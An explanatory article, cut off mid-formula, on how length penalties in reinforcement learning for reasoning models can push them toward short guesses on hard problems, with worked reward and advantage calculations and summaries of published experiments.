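# How Token-Length Penalties in Reinforcement Learning Can Make Models Abandon Hard Problems

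## How reasoning models are trained, and why developers charge for tokens

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought and measure its length in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because every token takes computing time, many developers deduct more from an attempt's score the longer it is. This length penalty discourages padding, but it can also discourage the long attempts that hard problems require. In some experiments, it has left models writing very little and solving fewer problems than before.

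### Where longer reasoning helps and where it adds nothing

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such training in detail. The company rewarded a general language model for right answers and for placing its working and its answer between the proper markers. Although no part of the reward depended on length, the responses grew steadily longer and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

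Length and accuracy rose together in that run, but this doesn't show that the extra length caused the improvement. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) varied the length directly in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They cut off the chain of thought at a set number of tokens, or appended the word "Wait" if the model was about to finish early, and recorded the answer. On 60 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 28.2% right with 500 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 55.8% with 12,000. Accuracy fell slightly to 54.9% with 16,000, because by then further reasoning changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The best length also depended on the problem's difficulty. In MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and about 7,500 on the hardest.

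Even without a length penalty, models adjust their token use to difficulty to some degree. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark study, found that average token use rises roughly exponentially with problem difficulty for essentially every model it covered. But models still use far too many tokens on easy problems, which is usually called overthinking. *CODA* (2026) describes it as heavy use of reasoning on simple problems, often through redundant steps or repeated checking, with little or no gain in correctness. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) reproduced a response from an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, that contained 13 successive solutions, and found that such models tended to write more solutions for easier problems.

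*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both easy and hard questions. The easy ones included how many centimetres there are in a one-metre steel rod, and most of the reasoning models tested used more than 1,300 tokens on questions of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 can run with or without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 97.4% to 99.3% on the easy questions and from 32.1% to 58.3% on the hard ones. The gain on the hard questions probably overstates the typical benefit, since the hard set kept only tasks on which a small model with reasoning had clearly beaten a large model without it.

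A more recent measurement suggests that the waste extends beyond trivial questions. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled provisional answers throughout each chain of thought to estimate where the model could have stopped. Across six open models, an average of 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point. The estimate relies on hindsight, so developers couldn't cut all of those tokens in practice, but it explains why they see room to cut some.

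Developers want models to use fewer tokens because users pay for output by the token and because models produce tokens one at a time, so longer answers take longer to arrive. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gave OpenAI's newest model the same drawing request at different effort settings. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high" and 88.71 cents at "max". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model partly on its use of fewer output tokens.

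### One training step

Most experiments with length penalties use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each training step, the model produces a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, for each problem in a batch. When DeepSeek trained the model described above, it used batches of 32 problems and sampled 16 rollouts for each problem.

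A program then scores each rollout. For math problems, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems, it runs the code against tests. The simplest score is a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The next part gives the algorithm its name. A raw score of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

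Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, r stands for all the rewards in the group, and Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO replaced, needed a second neural network, comparable in size to the model being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean as the estimate instead, which takes much less memory and computation.

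Finally, the algorithm updates the model, making the tokens of a rollout more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the formula keep each update small and hold the model near an earlier version of itself. When GRPO has only a final score for each rollout, it gives every token in that rollout the same advantage. It therefore encourages a pointless detour in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem, and discourages the sound first half of a failed attempt as much as the mistake that ruined it.

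Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is correct, earning rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The share of correct rollouts, or pass rate, is 25%, which researchers often use to measure how hard a problem is for the current model. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared differences by the number of rollouts. Some software divides by one fewer, which would give +1.5 and −0.5 here, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the behaviour of the estimate depends partly on this choice.

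With three correct rollouts out of four, the sizes swap, so each correct one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. In general, at a pass rate p, a correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as success becomes rarer. With correctness rewards alone, GRPO therefore strongly reinforces the occasional success on a difficult problem. If all four rollouts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the update.

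This calculation of advantages does not include length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. The update may even favour longer answers. The original version of GRPO averages each rollout's contribution over its tokens, so the penalty on each token of a wrong answer shrinks as the answer grows. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects a bias that *OR Else* reports can favour longer responses.

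### Four ways to charge for length

A developer who wants shorter answers usually changes the score and keeps the algorithm the same. In the formulas below, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length of the rollout in tokens, and L is the maximum length the developer allows.

**A fixed token price** charges the same amount per token on every problem. Lee and colleagues tested this one:

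reward = c − 0.3 × ℓ/L

A rollout that uses its whole token allowance loses 0.3. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so a short failure scores just below zero and a long one scores well below it. The same study included a version that leaves wrong answers at zero and gives correct ones a bonus for brevity, c + 0.3c(1 − ℓ/L). An extra token lowers the reward for a correct answer by the same amount under both formulas, so their length incentives differ only for wrong answers.

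**A penalty relative to the other correct rollouts** has no fixed price. The best-known version comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, though the Chinese developer Moonshot AI described a similar penalty for its Kimi k1.5 model at about the same time. Their reward is

reward = c × (1 − α × σ((ℓ − m)/s))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct rollouts for the same problem. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that a freakishly long rollout cannot produce a huge charge. The developer sets the strength α between 0 and 1. Wrong answers score zero at any length. A correct answer always scores above zero, however long it is, so in the raw rewards a long success beats a quick failure.

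Comparing lengths within each problem is meant to protect hard problems. If every correct solution to an olympiad question takes about 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token solution is average and gets an average penalty. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer on the harder MATH set, where accuracy fell by one percentage point, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose slightly. The percentage cuts were largest on the easier problems, as intended. But training lasted only 100 steps, so the results don't show what the same penalty does over a longer run. Arora and Zanette also used a different algorithm, RLOO, which compares each rollout with the mean of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation.

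Later work often uses the same idea with different details. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) used Arora and Zanette's reward as one of its standard methods of length control. *ERR+* (2026) instead measures length relative to all the rollouts in the group, right or wrong. It gives short wrong answers no bonus but penalizes wrong answers that are longer than average.

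**A target length** replaces the sliding charge with a step. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) deducts a set amount β from a correct answer that exceeds a threshold T:

reward = c − β if the answer is correct and ℓ > T; otherwise reward = c

The threshold is half the maximum length when the prompt asks for moderate reasoning and a quarter when it asks for short reasoning. Wrong answers earn no reward. A correct answer just under the threshold earns the same reward as one a tenth as long, so the pressure to shorten stops once the model meets the target. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reward with a step at a target length.

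**A hard limit** treats any rollout beyond a certain length as a failure. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) the reward for accuracy is

reward = 1 if correct, 0 if wrong, −1 if ℓ exceeds the limit

A wrong answer within the limit gets zero reward, and an answer beyond it gets less than zero. Almost all training runs have a milder limit, since every run has to stop a rollout at some point, and a rollout that stops before it reaches an answer normally counts as wrong.

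The table compares the methods on one group of four rollouts. It assumes a maximum length of 10,000 tokens for the fixed per-token penalty, a strength α of 0.2 for the relative penalty, a deduction of 0.2 above a target of 5,000 tokens, and a hard limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Rollout | Fixed token price | Relative to correct rollouts | Target length | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
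| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | −0.27 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

These scores seem harmless when the model can solve the problem with either a short or a long response. Both correct answers outscore both wrong ones in every column, and the shorter correct answer never scores lower than the longer one. But this group includes a correct answer of only 2,000 tokens, and many hard problems have none that short. The model solves them in some of its attempts, usually the long ones, and its short attempts are mostly guesses. *ERR+* rejects an absolute length penalty because harder problems draw longer responses, which such a penalty hits harder.

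## When attempting a hard problem earns less than giving up

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p when it writes L tokens, and let c now stand for the price of one token. If the developer charges that price on every rollout, right or wrong, a serious attempt earns on average

p − cL

The model also has a cheaper option, which is to write a line or two and guess. A guess of L₀ tokens that succeeds with probability p₀ earns p₀ − cL₀ on average. The serious attempt earns more only if

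p − p₀ > c(L − L₀)

Attempting a problem earns more than giving up only if the extra chance of success exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens. It usually does on easy problems, where a few hundred tokens greatly raise the chance of success, but on a hard problem many thousands of tokens may raise it much less.

### A worked example

Suppose the penalty is 0.00005 per token, so that using 20,000 tokens cancels the reward for one right answer. The model uses 1,000 tokens on an easy problem and solves it 98% of the time. It uses 12,000 tokens on a hard problem and solves it 30% of the time. If it guesses at the hard problem instead, it uses 100 tokens and is right 2% of the time. The table shows the average reward at this penalty and at two lower ones.

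| Attempt | Chance of success | Tokens | c = 0.00001 | c = 0.00002 | c = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 98% | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Hard problem, full attempt | 30% | 12,000 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| Hard problem, quick guess | 2% | 100 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

At the highest penalty, 0.00005 per token, the guess earns 0.015 and the full attempt loses 0.30. They earn the same when the penalty is (0.30 − 0.02)/(12,000 − 100), or about 0.0000235 per token. Full attempts use 42,500 more tokens than guesses for each additional right answer, but at the highest penalty, the reward for a right answer offsets only 20,000 tokens.

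The fivefold increase in the penalty per token lowers the reward on the easy problem only from 0.97 to 0.93, so a developer who sets the penalty by watching easy problems gets little warning of its effect on hard ones. Averages can also mislead. Suppose half the training problems are easy and half are hard, and the model switches from full attempts to guesses on the hard ones. At a penalty of 0.00005 per token, its accuracy drops from 64% to 50%, even though its average reward rises from 0.315 to about 0.47 and its average length falls from 6,500 tokens to 550.

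With an allowance of 12,000 tokens, the fixed penalty that Lee and colleagues tested is 0.3/12,000, or 0.000025 per token. This is just above the break-even penalty for the hard problem here, so attempting it would earn slightly less than giving up.

### Charging only the right answers

The hard attempt loses most of its value through its failures. It fails 70% of the time and pays 0.60 each time, which costs 0.42 on average. A correct-only penalty removes that cost. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a right answer earns 1 minus a small price per token and a wrong answer earns 0. An attempt is then worth

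p(1 − cL)

With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the hard attempt earns 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and the guess earns about 0.02, so the attempt is now the better choice. A right answer scores below a wrong one only when the total penalty, cL, exceeds 1, which at this rate takes more than 20,000 tokens.

Guessing becomes better slightly before that point, because the value of the long attempt approaches zero while the guess keeps nearly all of its value. For the hard problem in the example, the break-even penalty rises to about 0.000078, more than three times its level when failures were also penalized. That is a large safety margin, but *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that naively combining a length penalty with correctness rewards often lowers performance. A strategy's average reward doesn't fully determine what the model learns, because training compares individual rollouts.

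### Why a negative reward does not by itself cause avoidance

An average reward of −0.30 does not by itself train the model to avoid the problem, because the model can't decline a problem during training and each attempt's reward is compared only with those of the other attempts in its group. If all four attempts in the earlier group, of which only the first was right, run to 12,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.00005 per token changes their rewards from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Subtracting the same amount from every reward lowers the mean by that amount too, in this case 0.6, so the advantages stay the same.

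The length penalty starts to matter when the attempts differ in length. If one of the three failures had been a 100-token guess, it would have scored −0.005 instead of −0.6. The group's mean would have been about −0.20, so the guess would have had a positive advantage despite being wrong, and training would have made guessing more likely. The model learns to give up because a short failure scores much better than a long one, regardless of whether the scores are above or below zero.

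*Learning When to Stop* (2025) illustrates this with a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words. The penalty depended on each correct rollout's length relative to the other correct ones in its group, and the researchers centred it on zero. They hoped that the model could then raise a group's total reward only by becoming more accurate. But shorter correct rollouts still scored higher than longer ones, so the penalty could still shorten the reasoning and make the model less accurate.

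A constant added only to the right answers does not cancel, because the wrong answers stay where they are. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, built a reward around this fact, which they call the Powered Length Penalty. A wrong answer earns 0, and a right answer of ℓ tokens earns

1 + α/√ℓ

where α sets the strength. In practice this is a bonus for brevity that fades as the answer grows. Between 300 and 600 tokens the bonus changes noticeably, and between 7,000 and 10,000 it hardly changes at all, so long solutions compete with one another mostly on correctness.

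Ling and colleagues call this a "big reward" because right answers score above 1. The usual "small reward" subtracts a penalty from 1. In their comparison, right answers score between 0.6 and 1 under the small reward and between 1 and 1.4 under the big reward. Both scales give the same advantages if every rollout in the group is right, but different advantages if one is wrong.

RLOO, which Ling and colleagues used, computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the mean score of the other answers from its own. If three right answers score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, from shortest to longest, and a wrong one scores 0, the longest right answer's advantage is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so training does not encourage it. Adding 0.4 to each right answer's score raises that advantage to about +0.13 and lowers the wrong answer's from −0.8 to −1.2.

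They argue that this wider gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers kept accuracy fairly stable as answers became shorter. When the reward for a correct answer is small, a strong length penalty can lower a long correct answer's score almost to that of a wrong one. The model then produces fewer long correct answers, and accuracy collapses once its answers are shorter than the problems require.

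Their results fit this account but don't prove it. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model got 55.7% right with about 9,100 tokens on average, compared with 48.7% and about 9,700 tokens when they trained it with Arora and Zanette's penalty. The untrained model got 54.7% with about 12,800 tokens. The gap in accuracy may not come from adding instead of subtracting, because the two penalties also measure length differently and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Ling and colleagues also tried GRPO but abandoned it. When every answer in a group was right, dividing by the small standard deviation magnified the effect of differences in length, and answers shrank very quickly.

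### How a shortened model gets stuck

Even the big reward lowered accuracy when its strength, α, was high. When Ling and colleagues raised α from 1 to 10, the 7-billion-parameter model's average response length on MATH-500 fell from 2,015 tokens to 816, and its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.9%. On AIME 2024, length fell from 9,301 tokens to 7,242 and accuracy from 55.0% to 42.3%.

The break-even calculation can't explain this. With α at 10, a right answer of 100 tokens earns 2 and one of 12,000 tokens earns about 1.09, so in the worked example the full attempt would still earn more on average than the guess, about 0.33 against 0.04. Ling and colleagues had trained the model only on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems where short answers are usually right. The model apparently learned to write less there and did the same on harder problems, which weren't part of this training.

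This kind of habit can be hard to reverse if hard problems then appear in training under a fixed penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.00002, which is below break-even, a full attempt at the hard problem in the example earns 0.06 and a guess earns 0.018, so the model would do best to attempt the problem. But suppose it now stops after about 4,000 tokens, partway through the solution, and is right only 3% of the time. This half-attempt earns 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.05, less than either a full attempt or a guess.

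Training compares only the rollouts that the model produces. If these range from 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, none of them comes close to a full attempt, so the group contains no evidence that a 12,000-token attempt would have earned more. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.02 and, this far from the end of the solution, barely raises the chance of success. The shorter rollouts therefore tend to score higher, and training moves the model towards guessing.

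A modest cut in the per-token penalty wouldn't get the model to stop guessing. The half-attempt earns more than the guess only if the penalty is below 0.01/3,900, or about 0.0000026, roughly a ninth of the break-even penalty for the full attempt. Between those two values, the full attempt earns the most, but a model that has already shortened its answers may never learn to make one.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar slide in a model trained to generate search queries under a fixed length penalty. The model first reached a phase of short, direct answers with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, it lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries grounded in the user's input. The report notes that a short response may reflect an obvious request, or a popular query that the model guessed without using the input. A penalty based only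 on length treats both cases the same. The sequence fits the half-attempt trap, although a penalty that was too large could also have produced it.

### An older example from a textbook

The same threshold appears in a much smaller problem that AI students have long studied. The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* opens with an agent on a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. The agent starts in a corner and moves until it reaches one of two exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Every step carries a penalty, and the best policy depends on its size.

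With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the agent does best to take a detour that avoids slipping into the −1 exit by accident. With a penalty between about 0.09 and 0.43, it does better to take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk the slip. Once the penalty exceeds about 1.6, it does best to head for the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 exit.

*Markov Decision Processes*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides by Chen, Gao and Vanberlo, shows the best move from every square at this highest penalty. From the start, the best route leads to the −1 exit, four moves away, even though the +1 exit is only five moves away. From squares closer to the +1 exit, the best route still leads there. A high token penalty has a similar effect in that the model still solves problems it can finish quickly but gives up on the rest.

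An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* is to find every value of the reward per step at which the best policy changes. Its hint is that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with that reward. Similarly, the value of each strategy here, p − cL, falls linearly as the penalty per token, c, rises. The value of a 12,000-token attempt falls 120 times as fast as that of a 100-token guess, and the break-even penalty is where the two lines cross.

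Russell and Norvig calculate the best policy from a complete map of the grid, but during training a language model has to learn from its own rollouts how much reward a longer attempt would earn.

### The token price as a stopping rule

A per-token penalty can also guide the decision to stop partway through an attempt. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a small add-on that decides after each paragraph whether the model should continue or stop and answer. The reward for stopping is the accuracy of the resulting answer minus a penalty of λ for each token so far. They interpret λ as the gain in confidence needed to justify one more token. If λ is 0.00005, the next 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of a right answer by five percentage points.

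The gain doesn't have to come in the next paragraph. Let A be the chance of being right if the model stops now, and V the best value it can obtain from this point on, leaving out the tokens it has already written. Then

V = max{A, E[V′ − λΔL]}

Here V′ is the value after one more paragraph, ΔL is the length of that paragraph, and E is the average over the ways the model might continue. This is a Bellman equation, the kind Russell and Norvig use to solve the grid. The model should stop when A is at least as large as the value of continuing.

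In the half-attempt, the model has a 3% chance of being right if it stops after 4,000 tokens. Finishing the solution takes another 8,000 tokens and raises the chance to 30%. At a penalty of 0.00002 per token, finishing adds 0.27 to the expected reward and 0.16 to the penalty, so the model should finish. At 0.00005 per token, finishing adds 0.40 to the penalty, so the model should stop. The break-even penalty for finishing is about 0.000034 per token, higher than the 0.0000235 for starting from nothing, because the penalty on the unproductive first 4,000 tokens applies whether or not the model continues.

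Many other early-stopping methods end the reasoning once the estimated chance of a right answer passes a fixed threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that even the best such threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the optimal rule. Their proof uses two unfinished attempts with the same low chance of being right so far. One would be certainly right after one more token, while the other would stay wrong however long it ran. A threshold rule must either stop both or continue both. A low chance of success so far is therefore a poor reason to stop working on a hard problem if the rest of the solution could raise it.

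The test used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which had to give its final answer as soon as the add-on stopped it. The AIME figures combine the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

| Token price | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.7% | 1,219 | 48.0% | 9,873 |
| 0.00001 | 88.3% | 563 | 45.7% | 8,561 |
| 0.00002 | 88.2% | 532 | 44.6% | 7,969 |
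| 0.00005 | 88.0% | 496 | 41.2% | 6,412 |
| 0.0001 | 87.8% | 480 | 33.0% | 3,516 |

Raising the length penalty tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on the easy set and by almost 13 points on the hard one. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern. With a penalty of 0.0002, its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 67.5% to 29.4% on AIME.

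These losses came from stopping early, since the reasoning model had not changed. When Ehab and colleagues let the 7-billion-parameter model write freely after the stop, it resumed its reasoning inside the answer. At the highest token penalty in the table, it wrote an average of 5,220 tokens there on AIME problems and got 44.2% right.

The add-on could also get stuck in the opposite direction. When Ehab and colleagues trained it from scratch with a low token penalty, it learned to let almost every chain of thought run to the end. They solved this by starting with a fairly high penalty and lowering it in stages. Stopping early at first did no lasting harm because they had already generated full chains of thought and graded the answer at every possible stopping point, so the calculation still included the reward for continuing. A reasoning model that trains on its own shrinking rollouts has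 no such record of the reward a longer attempt would have received.

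## How comparison between sampled answers can punish a correct one

Under a correct-only penalty, a correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one as long as its total penalty stays below 1. But if the correct answer is long, its reward can still fall below the group's mean reward. Its advantage is then negative, so training makes the model less likely to produce that correct answer.

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a group of six answers. Three are correct, at 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three are wrong. Without a penalty, the correct answers each have a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1, and the wrong answers have a reward of 0. The penalty cuts the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, which lowers the group's mean to 0.255. The 4,000-token answer is now 0.055 below the mean, and Li and colleagues give its advantage as −0.17.

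The standard deviation, calculated as in the earlier examples, is 0.301, so the advantage is about −0.18. With the other common formula for the standard deviation, the advantage is −0.17, and without a penalty it would have been 0.91 instead of 1.

The penalty in this example is unusually strong. It uses Arora and Zanette's formula with a strength α of 1, but they require α to be below 1 and tested values from 0.05 to 0.4. With α at 0.4, the 4,000-token answer would earn 0.68 against a mean of 0.40, giving it an advantage of about +0.69. In this group, the advantage becomes negative only when α exceeds about 0.9.

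When more of the answers are correct, a weaker penalty is enough to give a correct one a negative advantage. In another example from Li and colleagues, eight of ten answers are correct and α is 0.4. The longest correct answer, at 6,400 tokens, gets an advantage of −0.02, while each wrong answer gets −0.72. That discourages the correct answer only slightly, but five other published length rewards also give it a negative advantage, and some of these are much larger. ShorterBetter, which penalizes each answer for how much its length differs from that of the shortest correct one, gives it −2.53, while the wrong answers get about −0.3.

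### When the sign changes

Suppose a correct answer of ℓ tokens earns 1 − cℓ, where c is the price of a token, and a wrong answer earns 0. Let p be the pass rate and M the average length of the correct answers. The group's mean reward is then p(1 − cM). Subtracting it from the reward of a correct answer gives

(1 − p) − c(ℓ − pM)

GRPO goes on to divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of this number but not its sign. RLOO gives the same sign. A correct answer therefore has a negative advantage when

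ℓ > pM + (1 − p)/c

At a length of 1/c tokens, the penalty cancels the whole reward. As the pass rate rises, the cutoff falls from near 1/c to M. The table shows the cutoff for a penalty of 0.00005 per token, which makes 1/c 20,000 tokens, and an average correct length M of 6,000 tokens.

| Pass rate | A correct answer has a negative advantage if it is longer than |
|---|---|
| 25% | 16,500 tokens |
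| 50% | 13,000 tokens |
| 75% | 9,500 tokens |
| 94% (15 of 16) | 6,875 tokens |
| 100% | 6,000 tokens |

If only one answer in a group of G is correct, p is 1/G and M equals ℓ, so the expression becomes (1 − 1/G)(1 − cℓ), which is positive as long as cℓ is below 1. Under GRPO the penalty doesn't even reduce the correct answer's advantage, because it shrinks only the one nonzero reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shrinking. A lone success among eight answers gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, with or without the penalty. This failure therefore affects groups with middling or high pass rates before it affects the hardest problems.

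In a group where every answer is correct, any answer longer than average has a negative advantage, however small the length penalty. Arora and Zanette calculate what happens when GRPO divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, their standard deviation is α/√12, and the shortest answer's advantage is (α/2)/(α/√12) = √3. The α cancels, so a tiny penalty pushes the model toward shorter answers as strongly as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, answer length fell quickly and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

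*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) acknowledges that some negative advantages for correct answers may be unavoidable when, say, 15 of 16 answers are correct. It offers a weaker guarantee by setting the penalty so that a top-scoring answer of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero.

A penalty with a step has a similar threshold. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a reward of 1 for correct answers up to the group's median correct length and 0.5 for longer ones. If half the correct answers get each reward, the mean reward is 0.75p, where p is the pass rate, and the longer correct answers score below the mean once p exceeds two thirds. *Think Twice* attributes a decline in training to negative advantages for valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens.

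A length penalty is meant to make long answers to easy problems less likely. It does harm if the model also learns to give short answers to hard problems, as apparently happened in Ling and colleagues' experiments.

The sign change also can't account for every loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a model with ALP, a length penalty that rises with the pass rate. The penalty was at most 0.0000001 per token and answers were at most about 8,000 tokens long, so the total penalty could never exceed about 0.0008. In a group of eight with even one wrong answer, a correct answer starts at least 0.125 above the mean, so its advantage couldn't turn negative. The model still lost accuracy as its answers got shorter. The more likely cause is groups in which the answers were all correct or all wrong, where dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies small differences in length.

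### Two explanations for the lost accuracy

*Think Dense, Not Long* derives the same expression for a correct answer's advantage and uses it to diagnose two flaws. The first is a diluted length baseline. The paper argues that a correct answer's length ℓ should be compared with M, the average length of correct answers, but the formula compares it with pM, which is smaller because wrong answers contribute nothing. Correct answers therefore look longer than they are, especially on hard problems.

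Rearranging the expression shows how far this is right:

(1 − p)(1 − cM) − c(ℓ − M)

The second part compares the answer's length with the lengths of other correct answers. If two correct answers differ in length by 1,000 tokens, their second parts differ by 1,000c, however many wrong answers are in the group. The first part is the credit for being right when others are wrong, which the length penalty reduces. With a per-token penalty c of 0.00005, an average correct length of 12,000 tokens and a pass rate of 25%, this credit falls from 0.75 to 0.30.

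But as long as cM is below 1, a correct answer of a given length gains when more of the others are wrong, because a lower pass rate raises the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Wrong answers do dilute the baseline, but the credit for being right more than makes up for it.

The other diagnosis is that the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. A fixed penalty per token takes a large share of the reward when correct solutions are long, and may be too low to remove padding when they are short. This accurately describes the raw rewards. But the paper also predicts the worst damage as the pass rate approaches zero, where a long correct answer gets a negative advantage only if the penalty cancels nearly all of its reward.

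The paper's main results fit the algebra better than they fit the paper's emphasis on hard problems. The table shows these results for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. DDCA is the paper's own method.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| RLOO, no length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
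| GRPO, linear length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Training with the linear penalty instead of RLOO lowered scores by 9 points on GSM8K and by under 2 on AIME. A second model showed the same pattern, losing 10 points and about 3. The comparison is confounded because the algorithm changed along with the reward and the training problems all came from competitions. Still, responses shortened most and scores fell most on the problems the model usually solves.

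An ablation that removed one part of DDCA at a time provides evidence about both diagnoses. Without the part that weakens the penalty at low pass rates, AIME accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. Without the part that compares lengths only among correct answers, it fell to 25.4%, a gap that chance could easily produce on 30 problems. Answers in this second version were also longer, at 11,111 tokens, whereas a diluted baseline that penalized correct answers too heavily should have made them shorter.

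The mismatch thus has better experimental support than the dilution. A steady preference for the shorter of two correct answers may be enough to wear away long solutions. Negative advantages are probably not the cause, because with two correct answers out of eight and an unweakened penalty, both would have kept clearly positive advantages at every strength the paper tested.

### Repairs that protect long correct answers

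The simplest fix, used in *Think Twice*, replaces any negative advantage of a correct answer with zero. Training still reinforces short correct answers and discourages wrong ones, but it neither reinforces nor discourages long correct answers.

DRPO handles correct and wrong answers separately. It builds on DisCO, an earlier method that raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones without computing a shared advantage. Each correct answer gets a weight

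w = exp(−ℓ/(λL)) / mean of exp(−ℓ/(λL)) over the correct answers

where L is the maximum length and a smaller λ means a stronger preference for short answers. The weights average 1 and are always positive. The training objective multiplies each correct answer's average log-probability per token by its weight, and a separate term pushes down the wrong answers, most strongly the ones the model is most likely to produce.

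DRPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length on four sets of math problems from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and the model lost 2.6% of its accuracy. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut the length from 2,975 tokens to 1,841, and the model lost 7.1%. On GSM8K, DRPO cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 1,563 tokens to 356, and the model lost 1.1%. Li and colleagues compared each method with its own version without a length reward, so DRPO's better starting algorithm doesn't explain the whole difference.

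DRPO did less well on the hardest problems. When accuracy falls, Li and colleagues' score is the relative cut in length minus ten times the relative loss of accuracy. On AIME, the smaller model's DRPO score was negative at all three strengths, from −0.14 to −0.73. Arora and Zanette's penalty scored between −0.69 and −1.18. Keeping the signal positive helped but did not preserve all the long solutions.

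DDCA splits the advantage into two parts:

A = A_acc − β × A_len

A_acc is RLOO's usual comparison of correctness. A_len is zero for wrong answers, and for correct ones it is

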